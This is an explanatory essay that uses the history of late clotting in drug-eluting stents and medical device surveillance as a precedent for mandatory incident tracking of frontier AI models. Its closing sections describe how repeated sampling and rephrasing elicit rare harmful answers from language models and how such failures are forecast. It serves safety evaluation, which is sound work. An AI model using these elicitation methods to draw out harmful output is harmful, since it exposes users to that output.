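# Drug-eluting stent registries as a precedent for mandatory incident tracking of deployed frontier AI models

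## Stents, late clots and three ways of watching a product after release

A drug-eluting stent is a metal mesh tube that holds a heart artery open and slowly releases a drug to keep tissue from growing back through the mesh. American regulators approved the first one in 2003, and within about three years doctors worldwide had implanted several million, according to the review *Delayed Neointimal Healing After Drug-eluting Stent Implantation*. In 2006 cardiologists began to argue over whether a few patients were developing blood clots inside their stents long after the procedure, in some cases more than a year later. Much of the later evidence came from longer follow-up of trials and from registries, which include patients whether or not they come to harm.

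Companies that build the most capable AI models also release products to very large numbers of people before anyone can know all the ways those products can fail. The European Union and California now require these companies to report certain serious incidents. Medicine has had such reports for decades. It also has two other ways of watching a product after release, and both count something that incident reports leave out.

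### Why the clots come late

Coronary arteries carry blood to the heart muscle, and fatty deposits can narrow them until the muscle gets too little. In 1977 Andreas Grüntzig, working in Zürich, opened a narrowed coronary artery from the inside with a small balloon on the end of a catheter. *Stent thrombosis and restenosis* (Byrne, Joner and Kastrati, 2015) describes what followed. Arteries opened with a balloon sometimes closed abruptly soon afterwards, and fairly often they narrowed again later, so in 1986 cardiologists began leaving a metal tube, the bare-metal stent, in the artery to prop up its wall. In one early study about a quarter of the stents closed completely, mostly within two weeks, because blood clotted in them. Giving patients aspirin together with a second anti-clotting drug, known as dual antiplatelet therapy, did much to make stenting safe enough for routine use.

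Restenosis, the renewed narrowing of the artery, was harder to prevent. Pressing a metal mesh into an artery injures the wall, and the healing can go too far, with muscle cells multiplying and growing in through the mesh until the artery is narrow again. A drug that slows this growth was an obvious thing to try. The first two drug-eluting stents, one carrying sirolimus and the other paclitaxel, reduced restenosis.

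Sirolimus and paclitaxel also slow the growth of cells that the artery needs to heal. A healthy artery has a thin inner lining, the endothelium, on which blood does not normally clot. Stenting strips much of it away. According to *The effects of stenting on coronary endothelium from a molecular biological view*, the lining starts to regrow within a day, from cells that survived under the stent and from the intact lining at either end. When the drugs slow this regrowth, some of the struts, the thin bars of the mesh, stay exposed to the blood, and a clot can start on them.

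Doctors have seen the bare metal directly. In a small study that *Delayed Neointimal Healing* recounts, Kotani and colleagues looked inside the arteries of 25 living patients with a fibre-optic catheter, three to six months after stenting. All 22 bare-metal stents had a complete covering of new tissue. Only two of the 15 sirolimus stents did, and three had no covering at all. The link to clotting comes from autopsies. Otsuka, Nakano and colleagues (2012), in *Pathologic Etiologies of Late and Very Late Stent Thrombosis*, compared 28 stented segments that contained a clot with 34 that did not. Where more than 30% of the struts were bare, the odds of a clot were nine times those in a fully covered stent. (The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5 to 22, about as wide as one would expect from 46 bodies.)

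Autopsies reveal little about how common bare struts are among healthy living patients. Slow healing also doesn't fully explain late clots. *Pathological Perspective of Drug-Eluting Stent Thrombosis* describes them in stents that tissue had largely covered, and Byrne and colleagues also blame inflammation around the plastic coating that held the stent's drug. But slow healing does explain the timing well. Early trials recommended the second anti-clotting drug for three to six months, which is suitable for a stent that heals on schedule. Otsuka and colleagues found bare struts more than twelve months after implantation, so some patients would have stopped taking the anti-clotting drug while metal was still exposed.

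Cardiologists call a clot inside a stent a stent thrombosis. It is "late" if it forms between 30 days and a year after implantation, and "very late" after that. Otsuka and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 15 randomised trials in heart-attack patients. During the first year, patients with early drug-eluting stents had, if anything, slightly fewer clots than patients with bare-metal stents (a relative risk of 0.80, with an interval that includes no difference). After the first year, they had about twice as many very late clots.

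Stent clots are so rare that even twice the usual rate would be low. For the stents in use by 2015, Byrne and colleagues put the rate at 1% of patients or less in the first year and roughly 0.2% to 0.4% a year after that. A hospital with 500 stent patients would see one or two very late clots a year and could easily attribute them to bad luck or to the heart disease these patients already have.

For the patient, though, a clot is far worse than restenosis. Restenosis narrows an artery gradually and usually leaves time for a second procedure, whereas a clot can block the artery suddenly, and the heart muscle beyond it begins to die. Most stent clots cause a heart attack, and death rates are as high as 20% to 40%. *Delayed Neointimal Healing After Drug-eluting Stent Implantation* summarises data on 15,157 patients with sirolimus stents, of whom 126 had a clot within a year. Of those 126, 53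 died and 55 had a heart attack.

### Fifty clots among how many patients

Suppose a regulator receives reports of 50 very late clots in one make of stent over one year. If 5,000 patients have that stent, 1% of them had a clot, which is between two and a half and five times the usual rate, and someone should contact the manufacturer. If 500,000 patients have it, the reported rate is 0.01%, which is implausibly low. At the usual rate, they would have between 1,000 and 2,000 clots a year, so hospitals probably reported only a small fraction of them.

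The 50 is the numerator of a rate, and the number of patients is the denominator. The numerator needs to be reasonably complete. The rate also has to account for time, since 5,000 patients over five years amount to far more exposure than 5,000 over one. Even then, it means little without another rate to compare it with, because bare-metal stents clot too, and people with diseased arteries have heart attacks that have nothing to do with any stent.

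### Incident reports, required studies and registries

Regulators and health systems obtain these numbers, or fail to, in three main ways.

| | Who enters the data | Covers unharmed users? | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Mostly manufacturers; also hospitals, clinicians and patients | No | Is something going wrong that deserves a closer look? |
| Post-approval study | The manufacturer, to a plan that the regulator has approved | Yes, among the patients it enrols | How often does a particular harm occur in this group over this period? |
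| Health-system registry | The treating clinicians | Yes, ideally every patient | Do patients with this product fare worse than patients with another? |

An incident report is a notice of one harmful event. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must send these reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and doctors and patients can choose to send them. Several hundred thousand arrive each year, according to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*. Almost all come from industry. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an expert committee report from the Institute of Medicine, gives a total of 150,210 for 2007, with 94% sent by manufacturers.

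The system's great strength is its breadth. A report can concern any device and any kind of injury, including one that nobody had thought to look for, and a few unusual cases can be enough for a signal, which is evidence that justifies an investigation but does not settle the matter. The system is poor at detecting delayed harm. A patient may fall ill long after the procedure and see a different doctor, who does not connect the illness with it. The Institute of Medicine observed that such events rarely lead to a report. The FDA warns readers in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* not to use the reports to calculate rates, follow a rate over time or compare devices, partly because many events go unreported and the reports do not show how often doctors use each device.

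A post-approval study begins with a question, before anyone has come to harm. The FDA can approve a device on condition that the manufacturer keeps studying it. Under the FDA's *Procedures for Handling Post-Approval Studies Imposed by Premarket Approval Application Order* (2022), the approval order should specify how many patients to study, which outcomes to measure and how long to follow the patients. The manufacturer then runs the study and submits the results. If it does not, the FDA may withdraw approval, according to the agency's *Post-Approval Studies Program* page. Most of the patients who enrol will never have a clot, but the study is useful because it includes them, which supplies the denominator for calculating how often clots occur.

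Its weakness is that the regulator and the company choose the size and length at about the time of approval, when they know least about what will go wrong. At a rate of 0.3% a year, a study of 2,000 patients would record about six very late clots annually. A stent with a rate of 0.4% would produce about eight, a difference too small to detect from one year's figures. Such studies are also slow. The FDA's recommended timetable allows two years to enrol patients, so the last patient to join reaches the one-year mark, when very late clots begin, three years after the FDA agreed to the protocol.

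A registry is a standing record that enrols the users of a product, harmed or not, and follows them. The Institute of Medicine lists "known denominators" first among its strengths. The Swedish Coronary Angiography and Angioplasty Registry (SCAAR) comes close to the ideal, since it covers every stent procedure in the country. The health authorities pay for it. The doctor who performs the procedure fills in around 200 items, according to *Impact of diabetes mellitus and body mass index on long-term survival*, a study built on the registry. *Effect of Stent Inflation Pressure and Post-Dilatation*, another such study, reports that since May 2005 doctors have also recorded any clot in an older stent when a patient returns for a new X-ray examination of the heart arteries. They do this wherever in Sweden the stent was implanted. Each citizen's personal identity number also links the record to the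 national population register, so a death enters the data even if nobody suspects the stent.

Registries can identify a bad product among similar ones. In 2007 Australia's joint-replacement registry showed that one make of artificial hip, the DePuy ASR, needed repeat surgery more often than expected, which helped prompt a recall in the United States. But counting every patient does not guarantee a fair comparison between stents, because doctors decide which stent each patient gets and the groups differ from the start. Otsuka and colleagues mention a registry study of heart-attack patients in which 4.2% of those with drug-eluting stents had died after three years, against 13.5% of those with bare-metal stents. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients, the advantage shrank, and the data were also consistent with no difference in survival.

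Registries also have practical problems. If a patient dies at home before anyone can examine the artery, SCAAR records a death with no verified cause. Registries are expensive to run, and outside a system like Sweden's, hospitals need a reason to take part. An American registry of implanted defibrillators has high participation because the federal agency that runs Medicare requires hospitals to take part. Other heart registries from the same professional society, without such a requirement, attract fewer hospitals.

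### Frontier models, developers and deployers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that can power chatbots, write software or carry out long tasks. Laws often define these models by the computation used to train them. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents (*California SB 53*, 2025). The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", is the organisation that trains and releases the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a bank that answers customers through a chatbot. A third firm may well have built that chatbot on the developer's model, and the EU's AI Act calls such a firm a "downstream provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Someone who chats with a model for private purposes is not a deployer under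 the Act.

The developer corresponds very roughly to the stent manufacturer and the deployer to the hospital, though a hospital knows its patients by name and a deployer may know only a user's account. Signs of harm can also be scattered across several companies, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that no single organisation can see all of them. They also note that testing before release cannot reveal every failure that occurs in real use.

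Denominators, meaning figures on how much AI is used, are even scarcer. For most kinds of harm, they either do not exist or are not public. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rising count of AI incidents may mean that people report more of them, that more people use AI, or that each use has become more dangerous. Without figures on use, researchers rely on proxies of varying quality. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) sensibly measures exposure to self-driving cars by the miles they drive, using California's official records. For deepfakes, it uses the number of stars that users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, have given the leading open-source projects, which measures popularity among programmers and is only distantly related to the number of deepfakes.

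Governments have so far mainly chosen incident reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which state legislators cited when they passed SB 53, proposed adverse event reporting for AI as a starting point that need not impose further requirements on companies. A report under SB 53 must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, but it doesn't have to include how many people were using the model.

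It is not obvious which of medicine's methods of monitoring products AI rules copy, or which would be needed to catch a harm as rare and slow to appear as a late stent clot. Chatbot use has little in common with implanting a stent in one known patient on one known day.

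## How late thrombosis came to light

The first alarm over drug-eluting stents came from incident reports of early clots. The FDA approved Cypher, the sirolimus stent, on 24 April 2003. By July, reports of clots had led its manufacturer, the Johnson & Johnson company Cordis, to write to doctors reminding them to follow the instructions and report any harm. On 29 October the FDA issued its own notice. It had received more than 290 reports of clots that formed between one and 30 days after the procedure, including more than 60 in which the patient died, and more than 50 reports of possible allergic reactions.

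The agency admitted it could not calculate a rate from these reports, or tell whether Cypher was any worse than a bare-metal stent. Dan Schultz, the FDA's head of cardiology devices, told CBS News, "We have a signal," but added that publicity since July had probably increased reporting.

The reports could not show whether Cypher caused more clots than an ordinary stent, because nobody knew what share of clots doctors reported. Cordis had distributed about 260,000 stents in the United States and the FDA had about 260 American reports, or one for every thousand stents. Bavry, Kumbhani and colleagues (2006), in *Late Thrombosis of Drug-Eluting Stents*, later pooled the randomised trials and found four or five early clots per thousand patients with either kind of stent. Cypher's clot rate was therefore roughly ordinary if doctors had reported a quarter of all clots, but about twice the ordinary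 rate if they had reported an eighth.

The trade publication The Gray Sheet reported in *FDA clarifies DES reports* that doctors and Cordis representatives had complained that the notice misled the public. The FDA published an update on 25 November. It now had more than 360 reports of early clots, but the clinical trials suggested a normal rate, and it called Cypher safe and effective for patients treated according to the label. The FDA closed the matter in October 2004, after data on 2,063 patients in a study it had required of Cordis showed no excess of early clots. That conclusion was based on 30 days of follow-up, so it did not cover clots that form after a year.

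By then doctors were implanting the new stents in large numbers. The FDA approved Taxus, Boston Scientific's paclitaxel stent, on 4 March 2004. Two FDA officials, Andrew Farb and Ashley Boam, wrote in Cardiac Interventions Today (2008) that drug-eluting stents were used in more than 80% of American procedures to open a coronary artery from the inside. But the FDA had cleared Cypher only for previously untreated narrowings up to 30 millimetres long, in arteries 2.5 to 3.5 millimetres wide, and the trials behind the Cypher and Taxus approvals had enrolled patients with stable disease and simple narrowings.

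### Four patients and forty autopsies

The warning about late clots came from doctors who had treated patients with them. *Late thrombosis in drug-eluting coronary stents after discontinuation of antiplatelet therapy* (McFadden, Stabile and colleagues, 2004) described four patients, two with each make of stent, whose stents clotted between 335 and 442 days after implantation. All four had heart attacks. According to *Understanding and minimizing late thrombosis of drug-eluting stents* (Rabbat and colleagues, 2007), the patients had stopped their anti-clotting drugs less than two weeks before the clots formed because they were due to have surgery, and two of them also had bare-metal stents, which stayed open.

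That second detail is stronger evidence than four cases usually provide, because both stents were in the same patient, who was off the drugs, and only the drug-eluting one clotted. But the four cases could not show how common late thrombosis was without a count of the patients who had received the stents.

Some late clots also turned up among reports of allergic reactions, where someone counting reports of clots could easily have missed them. Rabbat and colleagues describe a review of 262 such reactions, reported between April 2003 and December 2004. The reviewers judged that the stent had probably or certainly caused 17 of them. Four of those 17 patients had died with late clots, up to 18 months after implantation, and autopsies found inflamed arteries that had not healed.

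Pathologists then went looking for unhealed arteries. Joner, Finn and colleagues (2006), in *Pathology of drug-eluting stents in humans*, had a collection of 40 autopsies of people with drug-eluting stents. They took the 23 cases in which the stent was more than 30 days old and compared them with 25 similar bare-metal cases. The artery's lining had regrown over 56% of the surface on average in the drug-eluting stents, against 90% in the bare-metal ones. Fourteen of the 23 contained a late clot. That is a shocking proportion, but like any autopsy figure it says little about the risk to living patients. (The team called its collection a "registry", which it was only in the sense of being a list.)

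Several hospitals had meanwhile counted late clots among their own patients. Rabbat and colleagues list five such series, with rates from 0.3% to 1.8%. None of the five included a comparison group of patients with bare-metal stents.

### Ten clots in the trials, and a small study from Basel

The randomised trials did have a comparison group, but when researchers pooled them in 2005, with six to twelve months of follow-up, drug-eluting and bare-metal stents clotted equally often. Bavry and colleagues pooled 14 trials, with 6,675 patients and longer follow-up, and presented the result at a conference in November 2005, although it did not reach print until late 2006. Over the whole follow-up period, the rates were still almost identical, at 9.3 clots per thousand patients with drug-eluting stents and 9.0 with bare-metal stents. After the first year, however, there were 5.0 per thousand with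 drug-eluting stents and none with bare-metal stents.

This was the first of the findings to come from comparable groups of patients followed for long enough to detect late clots, but it rested on very little data. Only eight of the trials had more than a year of follow-up, and 5.0 per thousand amounts to about ten clots in some 2,000 patients. The estimated fivefold increase in risk had a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 19.5. For sirolimus stents alone, the increase was not statistically significant. Bavry and colleagues pointed out that the trials had mostly excluded the sickest patients, so the risk in ordinary practice could well be higher.

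The study that first drew the FDA's public attention, BASKET-LATE, was smaller still. It followed up a trial at the University Hospital in Basel, in which Matthias Pfisterer and colleagues had randomly assigned patients to drug-eluting or bare-metal stents to test whether the drug-eluting ones were worth their cost. For the follow-up, they took 746 patients who had gone six months without a serious event, stopped their clopidogrel (the second anti-clotting drug) and tracked them for another year. During that year, 4.9% of the patients with drug-eluting stents died of heart disease or had a heart attack, compared with 1.3% of those with bare-metal stents.

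Pfisterer presented the BASKET-LATE results in March 2006, on the last day of the American College of Cardiology's annual meeting. They were "almost overlooked" there, according to *BASKET-LATE Study Shows Higher Rate of Cardiac Death and Heart Attack* (2006), a report on Angioplasty.Org. He described a poor trade-off, which the American College of Cardiology's *Late Clinical Events Related to Late Stent Thrombosis After Stopping Clopidogrel* (2010) gives as 3.3 extra cardiac deaths or heart attacks for every 100 patients treated, in return for five fewer repeat procedures.

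There are good reasons to distrust those figures, though. The bare-metal group had only about 250 patients, so 1.3% is three people. Documented clots, along with the deaths and heart attacks they caused, explained only about a third of the difference. And over the full 18 months, the two groups had similar rates of cardiac death and heart attack. That suggests the bare-metal patients had done worse in the first six months, which BASKET-LATE left out. The study is decent evidence that drug-eluting stents shift the risk to a later date, but weak evidence that they increase the total risk.

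### Barcelona, Bern and Rotterdam

Two more analyses followed in September 2006, at the World Congress of Cardiology in Barcelona. Both were meta-analyses, which combine the results of existing trials. According to the review *Stent Thrombosis*, they caused an uproar that cardiologists came to call the "ESC Firestorm", after the European Society of Cardiology.

Edoardo Camenzind of Geneva had pooled the published results of the trials that won the two stents their approval. Zoler (2006), in *Excess Deaths, MIs Seen With Drug-Eluting Stents*, reported the figures. Of 878 patients with sirolimus stents, 6.3% had died or had a heart attack, against 3.9% of 870 with bare-metal stents. That is roughly 55 people against 34. For paclitaxel stents the rates were 2.6% and 2.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. (News reports said the rate with Cypher was 38% higher. The 38% is the gap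 as a share of the Cypher rate. Measured from the bare-metal rate, as is usual, the increase was about 62%.)

The result did not hold up very well. Patient Care Online's *Drug-Eluting Stents*, written in January 2007, gives Camenzind's three-year rates as 6.0% and 4.0%, with a p-value of 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Critics also faulted Camenzind for working from published summaries rather than individual patient records.

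Alain Nordmann of Basel presented the other analysis, which covered 17 trials. Nordmann, Briel and Bucher (2006) found no difference in deaths from heart disease, where fatal stent clots should appear, but an increase in deaths from other causes, including cancer. The odds of these other deaths were 1.7 times as high after two years, with a confidence interval that started at 1.01. Salim Yusuf, the cardiologist whom the congress had asked to comment, said he was "completely puzzled". Rodriguez, Rodriguez-Granillo and Palacios, in *Late stent thrombosis*, offered a possible explanation. Cancer patients often stop their anti-clotting drugs for treatment, and if one dies of a stent clot in a hospital that cannot examine the arteries, the doctors may attribute the death to cancer. This could have happened in some cases, but nobody showed that it explained the excess.

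The largest body of evidence on when clots formed came from two hospitals, in Bern and Rotterdam, that had followed their own patients since April 2002. *Bern Rotterdam registry* (Daemen, Wenaweser and colleagues, 2007) covers 8,146 people with drug-eluting stents, of whom 152 had a clot that doctors confirmed by X-ray examination of the artery. Ninety-one of those clots formed in the first 30 days. The other 61 occurred at a steady rate of about 0.6% of patients a year, with no sign of slowing after three years.

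The steadiness of this rate alarmed people. A risk that fades can be worth accepting to avoid a second procedure, but one that continues at 0.6% a year reaches 6% in a decade. Leif Thuesen, commenting on the findings of Daemen and colleagues, thought the rate would probably not continue, because such linear increases are rare in biology. He cited later data on Rotterdam's Cypher patients, only 0.1% of whom had a clot between the third and fourth years.

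Bern and Rotterdam had no bare-metal group either, so their figures could not show how many of the clots were due to the drug coating. Crawford, in *Late Stent Thrombosis*, adds that the records showed what doctors had advised about clopidogrel but not always what patients had taken. The count also left out anyone who died before an X-ray could confirm a clot. A much smaller registry, ERACI III, did have a comparison group. Rodriguez and colleagues report nine clots after the first 30 days in its patients with drug-eluting stents and none in those with bare-metal stents. Some patients had one stent of each kind, and every confirmed clot in these patients was in the drug-eluting stent.

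### The FDA's statement and the December panel

On 14 September 2006, days after the Barcelona meeting, the FDA publicly acknowledged a small but significant increase in deaths and heart attacks, possibly due to clots, in patients followed for 18 months to three years. It cited BASKET-LATE and Camenzind's meta-analysis. It said that the data could not yet establish how often the clots occurred or why, and that it still considered the stents safe and effective for their approved uses. It promised a public meeting of outside experts before the end of the year.

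The experts met in Gaithersburg, Maryland, on 7 and 8 December and first considered the approved, or on-label, uses. According to Cardiac Interventions Today's *FDA Panel Addresses Late Stent Thrombosis in DESs* (2007), they concluded that both stents caused slightly more clots than bare-metal stents, beginning a year after implantation. They saw no matching increase in deaths or heart attacks, and judged that the benefits outweighed the risk.

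The discussion was less settled than that summary suggests. Medical Device Daily quotes one member who was "worried, but not certain" about clots and a Harvard biostatistician who did not see a strong signal. Members agreed more about deaths and heart attacks. Patrick Serruys, a co-author of the Bern-Rotterdam study who spoke at the meeting, recalls in *FDA panel, 7 and 8 December 2006* that the chair insisted on a yes or no from each member, and all of them answered no.

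Much of the reassurance came from the manufacturers, who had the records of every patient in their trials. Gregg Stone of Columbia University presented a new meta-analysis of the same trials and found extra clots but no extra deaths or heart attacks. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA advisory panel weighs safety of drug-eluting stents* (2007), he attributed his disagreement with the Barcelona teams to his more complete data, since they had gathered some of their follow-up from conference abstracts and the internet.

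Eric Topol, a cardiologist advising the panel, objected that stent clots are so often fatal that more clots should mean more deaths. Stone and the chief technology officer of Cordis replied that the stents also prevent deaths, by sparing patients from restenosis and the repeat procedures it brings. Farb, for the FDA, suggested that the trials were too small, and his explanation fits the numbers better. About 870 patients in the Cypher trials had the drug-eluting stent, and at five extra clots per thousand they would have had four more clots and one or two more deaths. Around 59 of them died over four years from all causes, and no statistical method could find one or two extra deaths in that total. The panel's unanimous "no" therefore meant that nobody had detected an increase in deaths, not that the trials had ruled one out.

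Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic raised a different worry, that if clots kept forming, the late harm could eventually outweigh the early benefit. Few patients in the trials had reached four or five years of follow-up.

On the second day the panel turned to off-label use, meaning use in patients or conditions outside the approval. The FDA put this at 60% or more of all use, and Managed Healthcare Executive mentions estimates as high as 75%. These patients had narrowings where an artery branches, disease in several arteries, or a heart attack in progress. The panel agreed that they had more clots, heart attacks and deaths than on-label patients. But sicker patients do worse with any stent, and the panel's chair, William Maisel, said the same was true of bare-metal stents.

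Doctors needed to know whether such a patient would do better with a bare-metal stent, but there was little evidence on that. In Boston Scientific's registry of 2,585 patients, 4.1% of the complex cases died within a year, compared with 2.6% of the simple ones, but every patient had a Taxus stent. Sweden's national registry included both kinds of stent. It showed higher mortality with drug-eluting stents after the first six months, and this impressed many of the experts.

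The panel asked for a label warning that patients treated off-label might not do as well as those in the trials, but it did not recommend restrictions. It also wanted the label to cite professional guidelines, which advised twelve months of dual antiplatelet therapy for patients at low risk of bleeding. The trials had mostly used two to six months. For future stents, the panel recommended larger and longer trials, longer follow-up after approval and a single definition of stent thrombosis.

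### Did the required registries find it?

The studies that the FDA required manufacturers to run after their stents were approved did not uncover the late clots. The doctors who treated the first patients published the first cases, pathologists found the unhealed arteries, and academic researchers in Cleveland, Basel and Geneva made the early comparisons with bare-metal stents. Hospitals in Bern and Rotterdam kept a registry of their own. Cordis's American registry of about 2,000 Cypher patients collected data for only twelve months, according to Patient Care Online, so it could not record very late clots, which occur after the first year.

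Farb and Boam claim more modestly that the required registries, together with publications and conference presentations, showed which patients were at greater risk, such as those with diabetes, failing kidneys or stents in several arteries. That is plausible, since even a registry with no bare-metal stent patients lets researchers compare diabetics with other patients who have the same stent.

Regulation contributed more through the trials it required before approval. Yahagi, Joner and Virmani (2014), in *Insights Into Very Late Stent Thrombosis From the Wisdom of Pathology*, trace the concern about late clots to randomised trials that the FDA had mandated. That is fair with respect to the data, since Bavry and Camenzind both drew on those trials. But outsiders were the first to pool the longer follow-up and raise the alarm, and they had to work without the full records. Nordmann told reporters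 in Barcelona that it had been difficult to get raw data from the manufacturers, according to PharmaTimes' *Cardiologists stunned as studies question stent safety* (2006). Three months later the manufacturers presented their patient-level results to the FDA's panel. Maisel called the affair "both a success and a failure" of American device regulation in an editorial quoted in FDAnews' *NEJM Articles Cover Drug-Eluting Stent Safety Concerns*.

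## Why testing before release misses rare and delayed harms

SIRIUS, the main trial of Cypher before its approval, showed no sign of late clots. Doctors at 53 American sites randomly assigned patients to Cypher or to the same stent without the drug. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2003) covers 533 patients who received Cypher and 525 who received the bare-metal stent. In the year after leaving hospital, 25 Cypher patients needed a repeat procedure on the same narrowing, compared with 105 bare-metal patients. Two Cypher patients and four bare-metal patients had a clot, so on this evidence Cypher looked, if anything, safer.

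### What 533 patients can rule out

None of the 533 Cypher patients needed emergency bypass surgery, but that does not make the risk zero. If each patient's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among 533 patients is (1 − p)^533, which is still 5% when p is about 0.56%, or one patient in 180. Dividing three by the number of patients gives nearly the same figure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who hear of operations with no complications. It works for groups of more than about 30.

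The FDA had data on very late clots from far fewer than 533 patients, because SIRIUS had followed its patients for only a year. The agency's file had two-year results for 150 Cypher patients, 120 from a smaller trial and 30 from the first human study, and none had a clot. By the rule of three, zero clots in 150 patients is compatible with a rate of up to 2%, more than three times the yearly rate that Bern and Rotterdam later found.

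When a trial of n patients records no cases of a side effect, 3/n is an upper limit on its rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, points out that regulators advise companies to use 3/n for a side effect found only after approval, which can make it look more common than it is. The limit also assumes that the researchers looked properly for the side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any "zero events" claim to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched, how many patients they studied and for how long.

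Comparing two rates takes many more patients than putting a ceiling on one. Suppose very late clots occur in 0.6% of patients a year with drug-eluting stents, as in Bern and Rotterdam, and in 0.2% with bare-metal stents. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called the power of the trial, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of patients in each arm is then:

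(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.006 × 0.994 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ (0.006 − 0.002)² ≈ 3,900

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. SIRIUS had about a seventh of the patients it needed to detect the difference in clotting. With 533 patients in each arm, the expected result after a year is roughly three clots in one arm and one in the other, too few to support much of a conclusion.

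An increase in deaths is even harder to detect than an increase in clots. Stone, Moses and colleagues (2007) published the analysis that Stone had presented to the FDA's panel as *Safety and Efficacy of Sirolimus- and Paclitaxel-Eluting Coronary Stents*. They found that 5% to 7% of trial patients died within four years, or about 1.5% a year. If a third of the extra clots are fatal, a trial would need roughly 140,000 patients in each arm by the same formula, so no feasible trial could have settled the panel's argument over deaths.

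### Why a bigger trial would not have been enough

A trial can miss a harm because it enrolls too few patients, but also because follow-up is too short, the patients are healthier than those who will later get the product, or a second treatment delays the harm until after the trial. Enrolling more patients of the same kind doesn't solve the last three problems.

The length of follow-up mattered most for Cypher. In the trials that Stone and colleagues pooled, one Cypher patient had a clot between 30 days and one year, compared with four patients with bare-metal stents. After the first year, five Cypher patients had clots and no bare-metal patients did. A trial ten times the size of SIRIUS would probably have found no excess of clots with Cypher if it had stopped at one year.

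Even the later figures rest on few clots. If both stents clotted equally often, all five clots would still fall in the same arm one time in 16. The Taxus trials had nine clots against two, however, which brings the combined split to 14 against two. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about one time in 240.

When the FDA's advisers voted 8–0 for approval, their conditions included five years of follow-up for patients in the three main studies, according to the FDA's *Summary from the Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2002). Stone and colleagues later had four-year data from SIRIUS patients, but by then doctors had implanted the new stents in millions of other people. Even five years may not be enough, since *Incredibly late thromboses in first generation drug eluting stents* (Shaik, Mohammed and colleagues, 2009) describes three clots that each formed more than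 50 months after implantation.

The trial patients each had a single new narrowing and were healthier than many patients in ordinary practice. Stone and colleagues found one extra clot for every 489 patient-years with Cypher stents after the first year, or about 0.2% a year. The rate in Bern and Rotterdam was three times as high. Sicker patients probably explain part of that gap, but the studies also defined clots differently.

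SIRIUS patients also took clopidogrel or a similar drug for three months, so during that time the trial was testing the stent and the drug together. Stone and colleagues established what 13 of the 14 patients with very late clots were taking, and 11 of those 13 were not on a second anti-clotting drug. This is weak evidence that stopping the drug caused the clots, because the trials had not consistently recorded who else had stopped. Their protocols required only two to six months of treatment, so most patients without clots had probably stopped too. Better evidence comes from Farb and Boam in Cardiac Interventions Today, who list stopping early as an independent risk factor.

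Many cardiologists reacted by keeping patients on the drugs for a year or more, according to Science News' *Stents Stumble*. This may well protect patients, but a one-year trial then ends before anyone has gone without the drugs.

Health Imaging's *FDA weighs in on risks of DES* reported that Farb called for bigger and longer trials. But he and Boam also warned that requiring much larger trials before approval could keep better stents from patients. Such delays matter because a better stent can prevent further procedures. Cypher spared about 15 in every 100 SIRIUS patients a repeat procedure within a year. Farb and Boam preferred a large study after approval, big enough to show that no more than 1% of patients a year have a clot.

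### Three million clean conversations

AI developers can test on a scale that no clinical trial could reach, because a test conversation needs no patient and can take seconds, but they also release on a much larger scale. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million, a developer needs about three million test conversations without a failure. If the true rate is one in a million, a service that handles a billion conversations will produce about a thousand failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use.

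Collecting three million clean conversations is also harder than it sounds. Testers have to check every answer, and they often use another AI model to do it. If this grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will raise 300 false alarms, and any failure it misses will count as clean. The conversations also have to differ from one another. Asking a model 10,000 questions 300 times each yields three million answers but covers only 10,000 of the things people might ask.

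Asking a language model each question only once can miss rare harmful answers, because the model chooses its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, with its most likely wording, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times.

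Small changes of wording matter too. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to trick anyone. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million. For the worst of 25 rephrasings it was 28%. (The one in eight million is itself uncertain, since 10,000 samples are far too few to check it.)

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

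In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the frontier AI developer Anthropic, tried to predict rare failures from much smaller tests. They first estimate each test question's "elicitation probability", which is the probability that the model will give the harmful answer, even if it nearly always refuses. Most of the danger comes from the few questions where this probability is highest, so they measure how much the highest value rises as the number of questions grows.

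Suppose the worst of 100 questions draws a harmful answer one time in 10^6, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10^4. The tenfold increase in questions has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase will shrink it by a third again. The worst of 10,000 questions would then draw a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. If p is the probability that a question draws a harmful answer, the worst question's score, −log(−log p), rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this pattern. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

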